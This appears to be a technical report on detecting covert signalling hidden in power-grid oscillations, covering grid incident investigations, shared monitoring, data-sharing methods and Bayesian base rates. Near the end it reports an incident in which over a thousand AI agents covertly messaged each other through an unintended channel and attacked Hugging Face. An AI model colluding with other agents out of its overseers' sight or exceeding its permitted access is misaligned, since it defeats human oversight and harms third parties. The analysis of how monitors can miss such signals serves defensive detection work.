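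The coordinators had a hotline that could connect them all at once, but complications from an earlier call had disabled it. They had to ring their neighbours one at a time, which slowed the response and spread inaccurate accounts of the event. Staff at the Florida plant were also taking calls about conditions on the grid. They could see the valves opening and closing but not the alarm that would have shown them why, and they shut the turbine down because they could not regain control of it. NERC concluded that nothing the coordinators did had helped end the oscillation.

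Measurements available to NERC quickly pointed to a likely source. Confirming it took hours because the coordinators had no working way to inform each other simultaneously and no tools that covered the whole eastern grid.

That evening NERC asked every eastern coordinator for its PMU data. The combined data showed that a generator electrically far from Florida had kept oscillating for about ten seconds after the turbine stopped. NERC attributed this to a badly tuned voltage regulator and told the owner. Someone searching for a receiver might have mistaken this oscillation for a reply. Pooling data can therefore reveal more equipment that looks suspicious, and the analyst needs the owners' cooperation to rule it out.

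NERC recommended that coordinators install real-time tools to detect oscillations, tell local ones from widespread ones and distinguish forced oscillations from natural modes. It also called for better communication between neighbours, training for operators, common data formats and open-source analysis software. Finally, it recommended that coordinators consider jointly developing a system to detect and locate oscillations from PMU and SCADA data across the whole grid.

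### The Iberian oscillations of April 2025

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12.33 on 28 April 2025. A European expert panel found two oscillations in the preceding half hour, according to a summary of its factual report in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). The first, at 0.63 Hz, lasted from 12.03 to 12.08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The second lasted from 12.19 to 12.22 at 0.21 Hz, the frequency of a natural mode that spans continental Europe.

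Operators damped these oscillations by reducing Spain's exports to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the measures succeeded but raised the voltage, which stayed within its operating range at that stage. By 12.32 there were no notable oscillations. Generators then began to disconnect, and the voltage rose further, causing more generators to disconnect. The oscillations therefore contributed to the blackout partly because the steps taken to stop them raised the voltage.

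In June 2025, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) attributed two "forced" oscillations to possible internal anomalies at a generating plant. In its report, quoted by the Energy Institute, the operator wrote that the 0.6 Hz oscillation "may have originated" at a solar plant in Badajoz province. At the press conference, the operator blamed the plant's "incorrect operation" but refused to name the plant, citing confidentiality, according to Catalan News' *Spain's grid cites origin of blackout on large tension oscillations* (2025). According to Enlit, a Spanish government report also traced the first oscillation to a single facility.

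Outside engineers could not check the attribution without the plant's name or the recordings. The dispute was still going on in October, when Reversemode (2025), a security researcher's blog, reported that the utility Iberdrola planned to sue Beatriz Corredor, who chairs Red Eléctrica's parent company, over her statements. Red Eléctrica had not yet published its evidence.

In its final report, published in March 2026, the expert panel classified the oscillation as converter-driven instability, according to Kritzinger (2026) in *Modern system, modern rules*. Solar plants, batteries and direct-current links all connect to the grid through electronic converters. The controls of several converters can react to each other in ways that amplify a swing, even if no device malfunctions. The panel acknowledged that it had not fully determined which devices had interacted.

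If a fault at one plant drove the oscillation, that plant should send out energy, and the oscillation should stop when the plant shuts down. If several converters were reacting to each other, disconnecting any one of them might end the oscillation, and the plant with the largest swings might simply be the most sensitive. Both explanations could be partly right, since one plant with badly chosen settings may be enough to make a group unstable. An analyst would need synchronised recordings from the suspect plant, its neighbours and the lines between them to distinguish these possibilities.

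Those recordings were incomplete. According to Digital Substation, there were too few PMUs to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Modern Power Systems reports that the panel received good data on time from Portugal and France but had significant difficulty getting data from several distribution and generating companies in Spain. Some of their data were still missing in October, more than five months after the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) includes letters to the Spanish ministry and to Red Eléctrica requesting data for the investigation.

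The panel had 49 members and legal backing, and it was investigating the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. An analyst with a suspicious 3-megawatt pattern would have none of these advantages. Reporting rules would not help either. They classify events by their effects, so a message that disturbs nothing would never start an investigation of this kind. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the panel's finding that none of the oscillations before the blackout violated the criteria of the European incident scale. The Florida oscillation also fell outside NERC's event categories, and NERC examined it only because it had spread so widely.

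### The shared monitor for the eastern grid

A system much like the one NERC recommended, called ESAMS, was already under development. Eto and colleagues trace it to a research project in which four grid operators studied old PMU data together and concluded that they needed continuous monitoring instead. Work on ESAMS began in 2017. Its demonstration ran from June 2021 to March 2022 and eventually included seven reliability coordinators.

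The coordinators streamed their PMU data to PJM, which hosted the software. PJM's computers aligned the streams by time and checked their quality before passing them to the analysis programs. The system e-mailed every participant a report on the previous day shortly before eight each morning. From January 2022, it also sent notices of major forced oscillations as they happened. The participants met the researchers every two weeks to discuss the findings, which they often compared with the much larger data sets in their own control centres.

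The system used only 169 of the thousands of PMUs on the eastern grid. PJM supplied 106 of them, and ISO New England, the New York operator and Southern Company supplied five each. These were enough because the software only had to identify the region where an oscillation began, not the plant. It could do that by calculating the energy flow on the lines between regions.

Preparing the data was harder than analysing them. Eto and colleagues report that the start slipped by six months while the team developed ways to handle errors in the live streams. The algorithms came from earlier research but needed a lot of adaptation to run continuously. The team also found that operators needed common rules for naming their signals.

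Luo and Chen say that hosting a system for the whole grid on one coordinator's own computers was awkward in the long term. The version that went live in October 2025 runs on rented cloud servers in ISO New England's account. It takes data from 73 transmission elements, such as lines, in the ISO New England and PJM areas. These are enough to divide the grid into five regions: New Brunswick, New England, New York with Ontario, PJM, and everything else.

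Measurements from New England reach the cloud 3.74 seconds after the instruments take them. The final transfer takes only about 0.15 to 0.2 seconds. Most of the rest is buffering and processing in two computers along the way, which wait for late readings before passing a batch on. The system costs about $1,200 a month, including about $800 for the database.

Luo and Chen put the incoming traffic at about 2.5 megabytes every five minutes. At 30 readings a second, this would leave less than 4 bytes per element per reading, too little for a voltage phasor and a current phasor. The true figure is probably several times higher, but an ordinary internet connection could still handle it. Neither cost nor delay seems to be keeping other coordinators from joining, and Luo and Chen end their presentation by inviting them to do so.

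Neither version looks for deliberate signalling. The programs in the first monitored natural modes, forced oscillations and differences in voltage angle between distant places, because all of these can warn of a blackout. Eto and colleagues stress that the results were advisory and that each operator would decide what to do using its own systems. One program scored unusual combinations of angles, which comes closest to a general search for anomalies, but a load of a few megawatts would probably change the angles too little to affect the score.

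The reporting limits would also hide a small sender. The first version of ESAMS included oscillations of 2 megawatts or more in its daily report and sent immediate notices at 10 megawatts. The British trial described earlier used a 3-megawatt load, and usually only part of its variation would appear on any one line. ESAMS also stored its results for only about two weeks, so an analyst who became suspicious after a month would have to ask each operator for its own archive.

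### An independent sensor network

During the Florida event, NERC also had measurements from FNET/GridEye, a sensor network run by the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its sensors measure the frequency and angle of the supply voltage from ordinary wall sockets, so the researchers need the building owner's permission but no data-sharing agreement with a utility. NERC called the network one of the most effective ways to quickly understand how far the oscillation had spread.

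Four of the network's sensors recorded voltage angle swings of 9.26 degrees in Miami, 3.44 near Atlanta, 1.81 in Newport News, Virginia, and 2.18 in Fulton, New York. The largest swing was in the right state this time, but the swing in New York was larger than the one in Virginia, which is much closer to Florida.

FNET/GridEye's sensors do not measure current, so they can't show how much power a plant is producing or which way energy is flowing on a line. They are better suited to detecting a message than to finding its sender. A distant receiver that reads the grid frequency has no more information than such a sensor, so if the receiver can read the message, a nearby sensor of similar quality records it too. An analyst can therefore start looking without asking any company for data, but would have to run different tests on the FNET/GridEye archive because the network records grid disturbances.

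### What operators could share

Instead of sharing all their readings, operators could each run a test on their own data and share only the result, though they would lose some detection power.

Suppose the four PMUs in the earlier example, which record the same small oscillation with independent noise, belong to four different operators. The operators test 1,000 frequencies in a 62-second window and accept a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm for the whole group. An operator working alone with that false-alarm limit would detect the oscillation only about 5 per cent of the time.

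| What they share | Chance of detection | Delay after the window ends | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, acting on any one | 11% | Seconds, or until the next daily report | That one operator's test went off |
| Weaker alarms, acting when two agree on a frequency | 40% | Seconds | The frequency of each possible oscillation |
| Test statistics (the ratio of each frequency's power to its normal level) | 71% | Seconds | Every frequency with unusual variation |
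| Spectra with phase | 92% | Seconds | The size and timing of all regular swings |
| Raw readings | 92% | About 4 seconds | Output, line flows and every change in them |

With ordinary alarms, each operator discards a result just below its threshold, even if the other three have similar results. Lowering the threshold and requiring two operators to agree recovers some of this information. Each operator would then report about 1.3 frequencies per window by chance, which is too many for control-room staff to sort through but manageable for a computer.

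Test statistics preserve the weak results, so the group can add them up. Phase helps further because the analyst can line up the four swings before adding them. The 92 per cent figure applies only if the analyst already knows the order and lag with which the oscillation reaches the PMUs, for example from the shape of a natural mode. Otherwise, the analyst would have to try many alignments, and each attempt would raise the threshold.

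An operator who sees only the others' alarms or test statistics can't measure how much noise the PMUs have in common, so the operators would need to share raw data from at least one period to set their thresholds correctly. Otherwise, a change in load that affects all of them could look like four independent results.

In this example, companies that share raw readings detect no more than they would by sharing spectra, and they disclose much more. But raw readings let an analyst run a different test later. An analyst who has only the power at each frequency cannot check whether an oscillation reversed its phase every ten seconds, or whether a battery in one area switched 90 seconds after a plant in another. Most tests for a message, or for a response at another plant, need the original sequence of readings from both companies.

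As a compromise, operators could share test statistics continuously and keep raw readings locally, releasing them when the combined statistic crosses a threshold. They would have to agree in advance on how long to keep the readings, and two weeks would be too short to detect a slow code. A request for data would alert the operator holding the data. To guard against tampering, each operator could send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of every day's file. If someone later altered the file, its fingerprint would no longer match.

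### Why companies keep data to themselves

Negotiating permission to share data took longer than running the demonstration. Eto and colleagues report that talks began soon after the project started in 2017. The four original coordinators and the researchers finished their agreement in 2019, and the other three coordinators joined under a second agreement in 2021. All seven were grid operators with similar duties and wanted the project to succeed. Companies that compete with each other, or suspect each other of signalling, would have more reasons to refuse.

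One reason generating companies may withhold detailed recordings is that investigators could use them as evidence that a company's plant caused a blackout. The European panel tried to keep its investigation separate from the question of blame, and ENTSO-E emphasises that the final report leaves liability to the national authorities. This may reassure some companies, but nothing prevents a court or a regulator from asking for the same data afterwards.

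Pooling data can also expose commercial secrets. Second-by-second output can reveal that a generator is having trouble, how much capacity a rival has in reserve or how it responds to prices. As the Alberta case showed, detailed information about competitors may also help companies coordinate. The companies should therefore send their readings to an independent analyst and not to each other. Luo and Chen suggest having an outside firm run the shared monitor, mainly to spare coordinators the maintenance. Such a firm could also keep the data away from the participants' trading departments.

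Security rules also restrict sharing, because data on how a grid responds to disturbances could help someone attack it. NERC handles part of this problem by combining replies. It promises to protect confidential information in the reports that follow its 2026 alert on large computing loads, and it will anonymise the version it sends to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Anonymised replies are suitable for a survey of industry practice, but an investigator tracing a signal has to know which company each record came from.

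### Calculating a total without revealing the parts

Some cryptographic methods let several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret. The simplest, secure addition, works for the test statistics in the table because the operators need only the sum.

Suppose three operators find ratios of 5, 7 and 6 at 0.4 Hz. None reaches the single-channel threshold of 11.5. The sum is 18, which exceeds the threshold of 16.6 for three channels with a 1 per cent false-alarm probability. They can find this total as follows:

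1. Each operator splits its ratio into three random-looking numbers, ignoring any thousands in the total. The first operator could split 5 into 612, 250 and 143, which add up to 1,005.
2. It keeps one of the numbers and sends one to each of the other operators.
3. Each operator adds the three numbers it now holds and publishes the result.
4. The three published results add up to 18, again ignoring thousands.

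No single number reveals anything about the ratio it came from. The arithmetic is light enough to repeat for 1,000 frequencies every minute.

The protection fails if two of the three operators share their ratios, because they can subtract both from the total to get the third. With only two participants, each can get the other's ratio by subtracting its own. The method also assumes that everyone enters honest values. An operator that wanted to hide a sender in its own area could enter a normal ratio, and the others could not check it without seeing its readings. The total shows that something is oscillating at 0.4 Hz but not where, so the operators would have to disclose more to trace it.

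Operators can also hide details by adding random noise to the readings they share, but this makes oscillations harder to detect. If the added noise is as strong as the natural noise, a record has to be twice as long before a steady oscillation reaches the threshold. The single PMU in the earlier example would need a little over five minutes of data instead of 153 seconds.

Both versions of the eastern monitor sent readings to a common host under contract, without using secure computation or adding noise. Their results therefore don't show how well the cryptographic methods would handle missing data, late readings and clock errors from several companies.

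### Gas, water and data centres

The shared monitors described here cover only electricity, but power grids are coupled to other infrastructure. A gas-fired power station draws on a pipeline whose compressors may run on electricity, and a water company's pumps are a large electrical load. A controller at a pumping station could vary the station's demand, and the grid operator would see the result as part of the total load at a substation. The water company would have the pump commands but no view of the grid beyond its own connection.

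Combining the two records is harder than combining PMU data from two grid operators. Pipelines and water networks have no widely used equivalent of the PMU, so the analyst would probably have SCADA readings with different polling intervals and less accurate clocks. Physical delays are also much longer. A pressure change travels through natural gas at roughly 400 metres a second, so it takes about four minutes to cover 100 kilometres, while an electrical disturbance takes a small fraction of a second. A test for simultaneous changes in both networks would miss the connection.

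A useful first step would be for each company to share the times of unusual events and its register of planned tests. This would disclose little about customers or prices, and could quickly show that a strange pattern on the grid matched routine pump operation. It would work less well for continuous variation, which has no distinct events to list.

For data centres, the gap is also legal. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) explains that American reliability standards have traditionally applied to those who plan and operate the grid, and have treated electricity demand as an input. A power plant has to meet standards that don't apply to a data centre of the same size. When Dominion traced a two-hour oscillation to a data centre's backup power supplies, it relied on the owner to confirm the cause.

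### What large computing loads may have to disclose

NERC tried to close part of this gap with the Level 3 alert of 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions" for transmission owners, planners and operators. Data centres did not receive the alert. Recipients had to report their progress by 3 August by answering 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC can't penalise recipients for not taking the actions.

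Several of the actions would give an analyst useful information about a computing load:

| Information | Use in a search for signalling |
|---|---|
| What the facility does, such as AI training, running trained models or cryptocurrency mining | Suggests which benign patterns to expect |
| Highest and lowest demand, and the fastest planned change in demand | Sets limits on ordinary operation |
| Settings of backup power supplies and protective devices | Helps to explain fast oscillations and sudden disconnections |
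| Notice to nearby plants of commissioning tests | Adds planned disturbances to the register |
| Recordings of electrical behaviour during disturbances | Provides data to compare with the grid's own |

NERC wants the rate of change in megawatts per minute, which suits a facility that is starting up or shutting down. But the same figure could also describe a rapid oscillation, and an analyst would need the waveform to tell which it was. For example, a load that swings 10 megawatts either side of its average at 0.4 Hz changes at up to 25 megawatts a second, or about 1,500 megawatts a minute, but its average demand over a minute hardly moves.

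Recordings from computing loads are the most important data to share. NERC wants transmission owners to install fault recorders at these loads, or get access to existing ones, and share the data with coordinators investigating a disturbance. The recorders should run continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one when triggered. A message carried by small changes in load would not trigger the switch, so an analyst would have only the continuous record. NERC leaves that record's sampling rate and retention period to be decided for each facility. A record kept for a year at 30 readings a second would support most of the tests described earlier, but one kept for a month at one reading a minute would support very few.

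In July FERC made NERC's voluntary plan compulsory. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that NERC had to file mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year, along with criteria for which facilities to register. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027. Registration would make data centres directly accountable for the first time, whereas the May alert reaches them only through the companies that connect them.

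The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*. They still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, gives the threshold as 50 megawatts for loads connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC's draft registration criteria had started at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts.

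Patel reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM's filing of 16 November would put every load of 50 megawatts or more at a single location on a registry, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The registry would set a baseline for the transmission service each load already has, not measure how its demand varies. After an incident on 22 July, PJM also filed rules to keep large computing loads connected during disturbances. It asked for its new transmission services and related changes to take effect on 16 March 2027.

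The size threshold makes sense for protecting the grid, since a larger load can do more damage when it swings or disconnects, but it is much less suited to finding a sender. A 49-megawatt data centre would fall below the threshold, yet could match the 3 megawatts of the British trial by varying about 6 per cent of its demand.

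## What an alarm is worth when signalling is rare and each operator sees only a part

Better records and shared data make tests for signalling more reliable. But the probability that a suspicious pattern is a message also depends on how often anyone sends one. If messages are rare enough, even a good test will produce mostly false alarms.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should change an analyst's opinion. Its simplest form uses odds:

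odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one message for every four benign patterns, or a probability of 20 per cent. The odds before a test are called the prior odds. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of real messages and 5 per cent of benign patterns. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, so it multiplies the prior odds by 18. If the test does not flag a pattern, the ratio is 10/95, which cuts the prior odds to about a ninth.

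People often overlook the prior odds. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing a million people would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick, along with 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease.

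Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for intruders. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If the software caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, which he considered more realistic, the share would fall only to 58 per cent. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it far more, to about 2 per cent, even if the software caught every intrusion.

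He compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Those that looked for anything unusual had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that recognised known attacks came close to the requirement, but they were much less likely to detect new ones. The detectors are now decades old, but the comparison is still relevant. Nobody has a confirmed message in grid telemetry from which to build a signature, so an analyst has to look for anything unusual.

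Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms network staff would tolerate, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. That research suggested that most operators have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

### A year of alarms

Suppose a grid operator has 420 benign oscillation alarms a year, and real signalling causes one alarm in ten years. Suppose also that an analyst using tests identifies 90 per cent of real messages and mistakes 5 per cent of benign alarms for messages. The figure of 420 is close to New England's annual rate, but the others are assumptions, and nobody has measured their true values.

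In an average year, the analyst would make 21 false findings and 0.09 true ones, so about 0.4 per cent of findings would be real. Even if the analyst recognised every real message, that share would rise only to 0.5 per cent. For half of the findings to be real, the tests could misclassify no more than about one in 4,700 benign alarms.

A misjudgement rate that low would be hard to demonstrate. If there are no mistakes in n trials, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. The analyst would therefore have to judge about 14,000 benign alarms without a mistake, which would take 33 years at 420 alarms a year. Archives from other grids could shorten the wait, but only if their benign alarms have similar causes.

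The result also depends on whether the analyst judges each alarm or each event, because one oscillation can set off several alarms. The counts given earlier suggest that New England had about 125 separate events a year. If the analyst judged each event once, there would be about six false findings a year, and 1.4 per cent of findings would be real. Axelsson lists this choice of unit among the problems his calculation leaves open.

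### Combining evidence from two operators

Suppose the sender's and receiver's plants are in different operators' areas. The assumed figures give prior odds of 1 to 4,200 for each alarm. The likelihood ratios in this table are also assumptions, and the calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent.

| Evidence so far | New likelihood ratio | Odds of a message | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
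| An alarm, not yet examined | None | 1 to 4,200 | 0.02% |
| The sender's operator finds a pattern that the plant's process does not explain | 20 | 1 to 210 | 0.5% |
| The receiver's operator also finds unexplained behaviour | 20 | 1 to 10.5 | 9% |
| The timing of the two records matches | 50 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |

The sender's operator alone can reach at most 0.5 per cent, which is too little to justify taking a controller out of service or accusing another company. If the two operators exchange conclusions, they reach 9 per cent. For the last step they need each other's readings, because comparing the timing requires both records.

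Two operators can get a likelihood ratio of 50 from one day of data. Suppose each marks every hour as high or low, based on their own plant's unexplained output. Each record alone looks like a series of coin tosses, whether or not the plants are linked. Without a link, the records will agree in about 12 of the 24 hours. If a link makes them agree three-quarters of the time, they will match in about 18. At least 18 matches would occur on 61 per cent of days with a link and 1.1 per cent of days without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 54. With fewer than 18 matches, the ratio would be 0.4, and the probability would drop from 9 per cent to less than 4.

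### When one disturbance moves both records

The operators can multiply their two ratios of 20 only if, when no message is present, a false finding by one operator doesn't make a false finding by the other more likely. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007), in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications*, consider this a reasonable assumption when the noise comes from each sensor's limited accuracy. They warn that it may fail when the observed process is random or the sensors are subject to external noise. Both conditions are normal on a power grid.

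While the Florida oscillation of January 2019 was still developing, ISO New England's software sent an e-mail, which Maslennikov reproduces, placing the source outside New England, in the direction of New York. Alarms in New England and other areas all had the same cause, so an analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios would have counted one fault several times.

Even slight dependence between the operators' errors greatly weakens their combined evidence. Suppose each operator's ratio of 20 comes from recognising 90 per cent of messages and mistaking 4.5 per cent of benign patterns for messages. If a tenth of the first operator's false findings come from disturbances that always mislead the second operator too, the second ratio falls from 20 to 6.4, and the two findings together give a 3 per cent probability of signalling instead of 9 per cent. If half of the false findings have such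 a cause, the second ratio falls to 1.7 and the probability to 0.8 per cent.

A timing test is even more vulnerable, because a shared disturbance moves both records at nearly the same moment. The operators should first remove the part of each record explained by the plant's normal response to frequency, then measure how often unrelated plants still match. If 5 per cent of unrelated pairs pass the 24-hour test instead of 1.1 per cent, the test's ratio falls from 54 to 12.

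### The cost of searching many pairs

In the 24-hour example, the operators already knew which two plants to compare. Without a suspected pair, they would have to test every pair. A grid with 200 controllers has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, so a test with a false-alarm probability of 0.1 per cent would flag about 20 unrelated pairs. If only one pair were signalling and the test had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, about 4 per cent of the flagged pairs would be signalling.

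Knowing the sender reduces the search to 199 possible receivers, but that is still too many for a weak test. With a false-alarm probability of 1.1 per cent, about two of the 199 would match by chance, and the chance of at least one such match would be 90 per cent. Finding that some receiver matches would therefore have a likelihood ratio barely above 1. The ratio of 54 applies only if the operators chose the receiver for other reasons before looking at the timing.

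The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false pair below 5 per cent, each of the 19,900 tests must have a false-alarm probability of about one in 400,000. With the coherence test described earlier, this requires a record a little less than twice as long as a probability of one in 1,000 would.

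A false-alarm probability of one in 400,000 is hard to check. It comes from a formula that assumes unrelated noise, and a small error in that assumption can change so small a probability by a large factor. An analyst can test the formula by shifting one plant's record by several days and repeating the whole search. The shifted records can't contain a real exchange at the original delay, so any matches show how often the test gives false ones. However, the shift also removes the effect of shared disturbances, so the measured rate is only a lower limit on the false-alarm rate.

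Another common correction controls the share of false pairs among those reported, instead of the chance of reporting any at all. The analyst ranks the pairs from strongest to weakest evidence and relaxes the threshold as more pairs pass. If many pairs were signalling, this would find more of them than Bonferroni's correction. With one real pair among 19,900, it helps little, because the strongest result still has to pass almost the same threshold.

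False pairs also tend to come in groups. A single disturbance that moves 20 plants together can produce 190 matching pairs, so a search might give no false pairs for weeks and then hundreds in a day. A group of that size is a reason to look for a common cause before examining the individual pairs.

A second set of data offers more protection than a stricter threshold alone. If the operators retest the 20 false pairs on a new record at the same threshold, only 0.02 pairs should pass by chance on average. But pairs with a lasting benign connection, such as two solar plants under the same clouds, would pass every time.

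### What yes-or-no alarms leave out

Engineers have worked on a similar problem since the early days of networked radar, when sending all the raw data to one place was too expensive. In *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, Tenney and Sandell (1981) treated the detectors as a team whose members make separate decisions about the same event. The best alarm threshold for one member then depends on the other's. If only one of two operators needs to notice a message, and a second alarm only creates extra work, each can use a higher threshold than it would need alone.

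Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, added a rule for combining the decisions. Let Dᵢ be operator i's detection probability and Fᵢ its false-alarm probability. If the decisions are independent, each operator contributes

ln(Dᵢ / Fᵢ) for an alarm, or ln((1 − Dᵢ) / (1 − Fᵢ)) for no alarm

and the centre decides that there is a message if the total exceeds a threshold set by the prior odds and the costs of being wrong. This is Bayes' rule with logarithms, so that the ratios add instead of multiplying. Suppose an operator with 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms reports an alarm, while one with 60 and 20 per cent does not. A simple vote would be a tie. The rule gives ratios of 18 and 0.5, so the evidence still favours a message by a factor of 9.

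Combining yes-or-no alarms can work well. This table assumes operators with independent errors, each of whom could detect the message with the same probability:

| Rule for a joint alarm | Detection probability | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|
| One operator alone | 90% | 5% |
| Either of two operators | 99% | 9.8% |
| Both of two operators | 81% | 0.3% |
| At least two of three operators | 97% | 0.7% |

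Both columns improve with three operators, but with two, one improves and the other gets worse. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, likewise found that a group of three or more sensors can outperform its most reliable member even if each sensor sends only its decision. When the sensors also sent one or more bits about the quality of their decisions, the group's performance was comparable to that of a test on all the raw data.

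Chamberland and Veeravalli similarly find that, in most detection problems, a few bits seem to hold most of the useful information in a single observation. If the total amount of data is limited, many sensors that each send one bit can even be better than a few that send detailed readings. This holds for a fixed signal in Gaussian noise, and it would suit a network of cheap frequency sensors better than a search among a fixed number of plants.

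But the best rule is hard to find. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) gives 168 sensible ways to combine yes-or-no decisions from four detectors, and 7,581 from five. Each would also need its own set of thresholds. The paper adds that the optimal solution is generally intractable when the observations depend on each other. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated decisions, but the extended rule requires the correlations within every group of detectors. For the seven coordinators in the eastern grid's first shared monitor, that would mean 120 correlations when there is no message and another 120 when there is one, and no one could estimate the second set without real examples.

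All these results assume that each detector's own observations contain some evidence. In the 24-hour example they contain none, because each record looks like coin tosses with or without a link, so an alarm from either operator would have a likelihood ratio of 1. If each operator could send a single bit, the natural choice would be its reading for one agreed hour, and a match between the two readings would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

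*On Binary Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (Haim and Kochman, 2018) describes the general limit. If each operator's record has the same statistics under both explanations, and the operators send messages whose length becomes negligible relative to the record as it grows, the chance of error cannot fall exponentially with the length of the record. It can if they share the readings. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Collaborative Detection* (2018) shows that one bit on each communication link is enough to achieve the fastest exponential fall in error possible with such short messages. That bit reports only whether a record looks typical by itself, so sending more alarms of this kind would not reveal that the timing in different records is related.

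Haim and Kochman note that if the operators share only a fraction of their readings, the error still falls exponentially, but at that fraction of the rate for sharing all of them. In the example, sharing 12 of the 24 hours and requiring at least nine matches would reduce the likelihood ratio from 54 to about 9.

Compressing the record can do better than leaving out half of it. In *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence*, Wu and Watanabe (2026) consider a case in which one party sends a description of its record and the other compares that description with its own record. They derive exactly how fast the chance of missing a link can fall as the record grows, given a limited number of bits per reading. An existing method achieves this rate by sending a coarse version of the record. Han, who had earlier refined the analysis of this method, conjectured a simpler formula for the limit,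 but the rate can be higher than that formula gives.

They also solve a version in which both parties know a third record that may influence the other two. This resembles the case of two operators who can both measure the grid frequency and want to know whether their plants are linked in some other way. The theory assumes known probabilities, readings that are independent from one moment to the next, and very long records. Real telemetry meets none of these conditions exactly, so the results are more useful for deciding what kind of data to exchange than for predicting an operator's error rate.

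### Choosing a prior without a confirmed case

The 83 per cent probability depends on assuming one real case in ten years, for which there is no data. Axelsson, who had the same problem, called his base rates subjective and suggested replacing them with observed frequencies or a model of how intrusions occur.

Observed frequencies do not yet help much in estimating what share of alarms are messages. Even if someone had checked all 1,200 of ISO New England's alarms perfectly and found no messages, the true share could still be as high as one in 400, about ten times the assumed value.

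The actual share is probably much lower. A sender needs control over one plant's output, a receiver needs access to suitable measurements, and the two have to agree on a code. The channel is also very slow, taking a quarter of an hour to send the 120-bit reset command. People who can reprogram two controllers can usually communicate by telephone or internet instead. The physical channel is attractive mainly when every other route is cut off or monitored, which is the case at few plants.

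The best evidence against an extremely low prior comes from AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer-security tasks. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service that was not intended for communication.

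Agents were already using the same service to communicate in June. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of the service without the old messages, but agents launched on 7 July were communicating again within about a day. Many of the agents that looked for help had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. A reason to cooperate and a medium that others could read were therefore enough for agents to communicate, without anyone setting up a channel for them.

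However, that medium was digital and carried readable text quickly with little noise, while a grid would carry a few bits a minute among thousands of other disturbances. Many of the agents were also copies of the same model with similar tasks, which may have helped them understand each other's messages. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

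METR does not give the exact number of agents launched, but it was at least 20,000, so 1,200 is at most 6 per cent. This figure is not a suitable base rate for power plants, because most plant controllers run a fixed program and cannot discover anything. The incident is relevant to sites where a general-purpose AI agent can vary one physical quantity and read another that other agents affect. An analyst could reasonably use a prior ten times higher for those sites, and a lower one for a plant with an ordinary governor. The factor of ten is a judgement and does not come from METR's data.

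| Prior odds | After the sender's evidence | After the receiver's evidence | After the timing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 420 | 5% | 49% | 98% |
| 1 to 4,200 | 0.5% | 9% | 83% |
| 1 to 42,000 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 32% |

The sender's evidence alone is weak under all three priors, so analysts who disagree about the base rate can still agree not to act on it, though they would disagree about the later steps. A report should therefore give the likelihood ratio separately from the prior, so that readers can apply their own prior. The analyst must also avoid counting a fact in both. For example, if the presence of an AI controller has already raised the prior, it can't also be part of the likelihood ratio.

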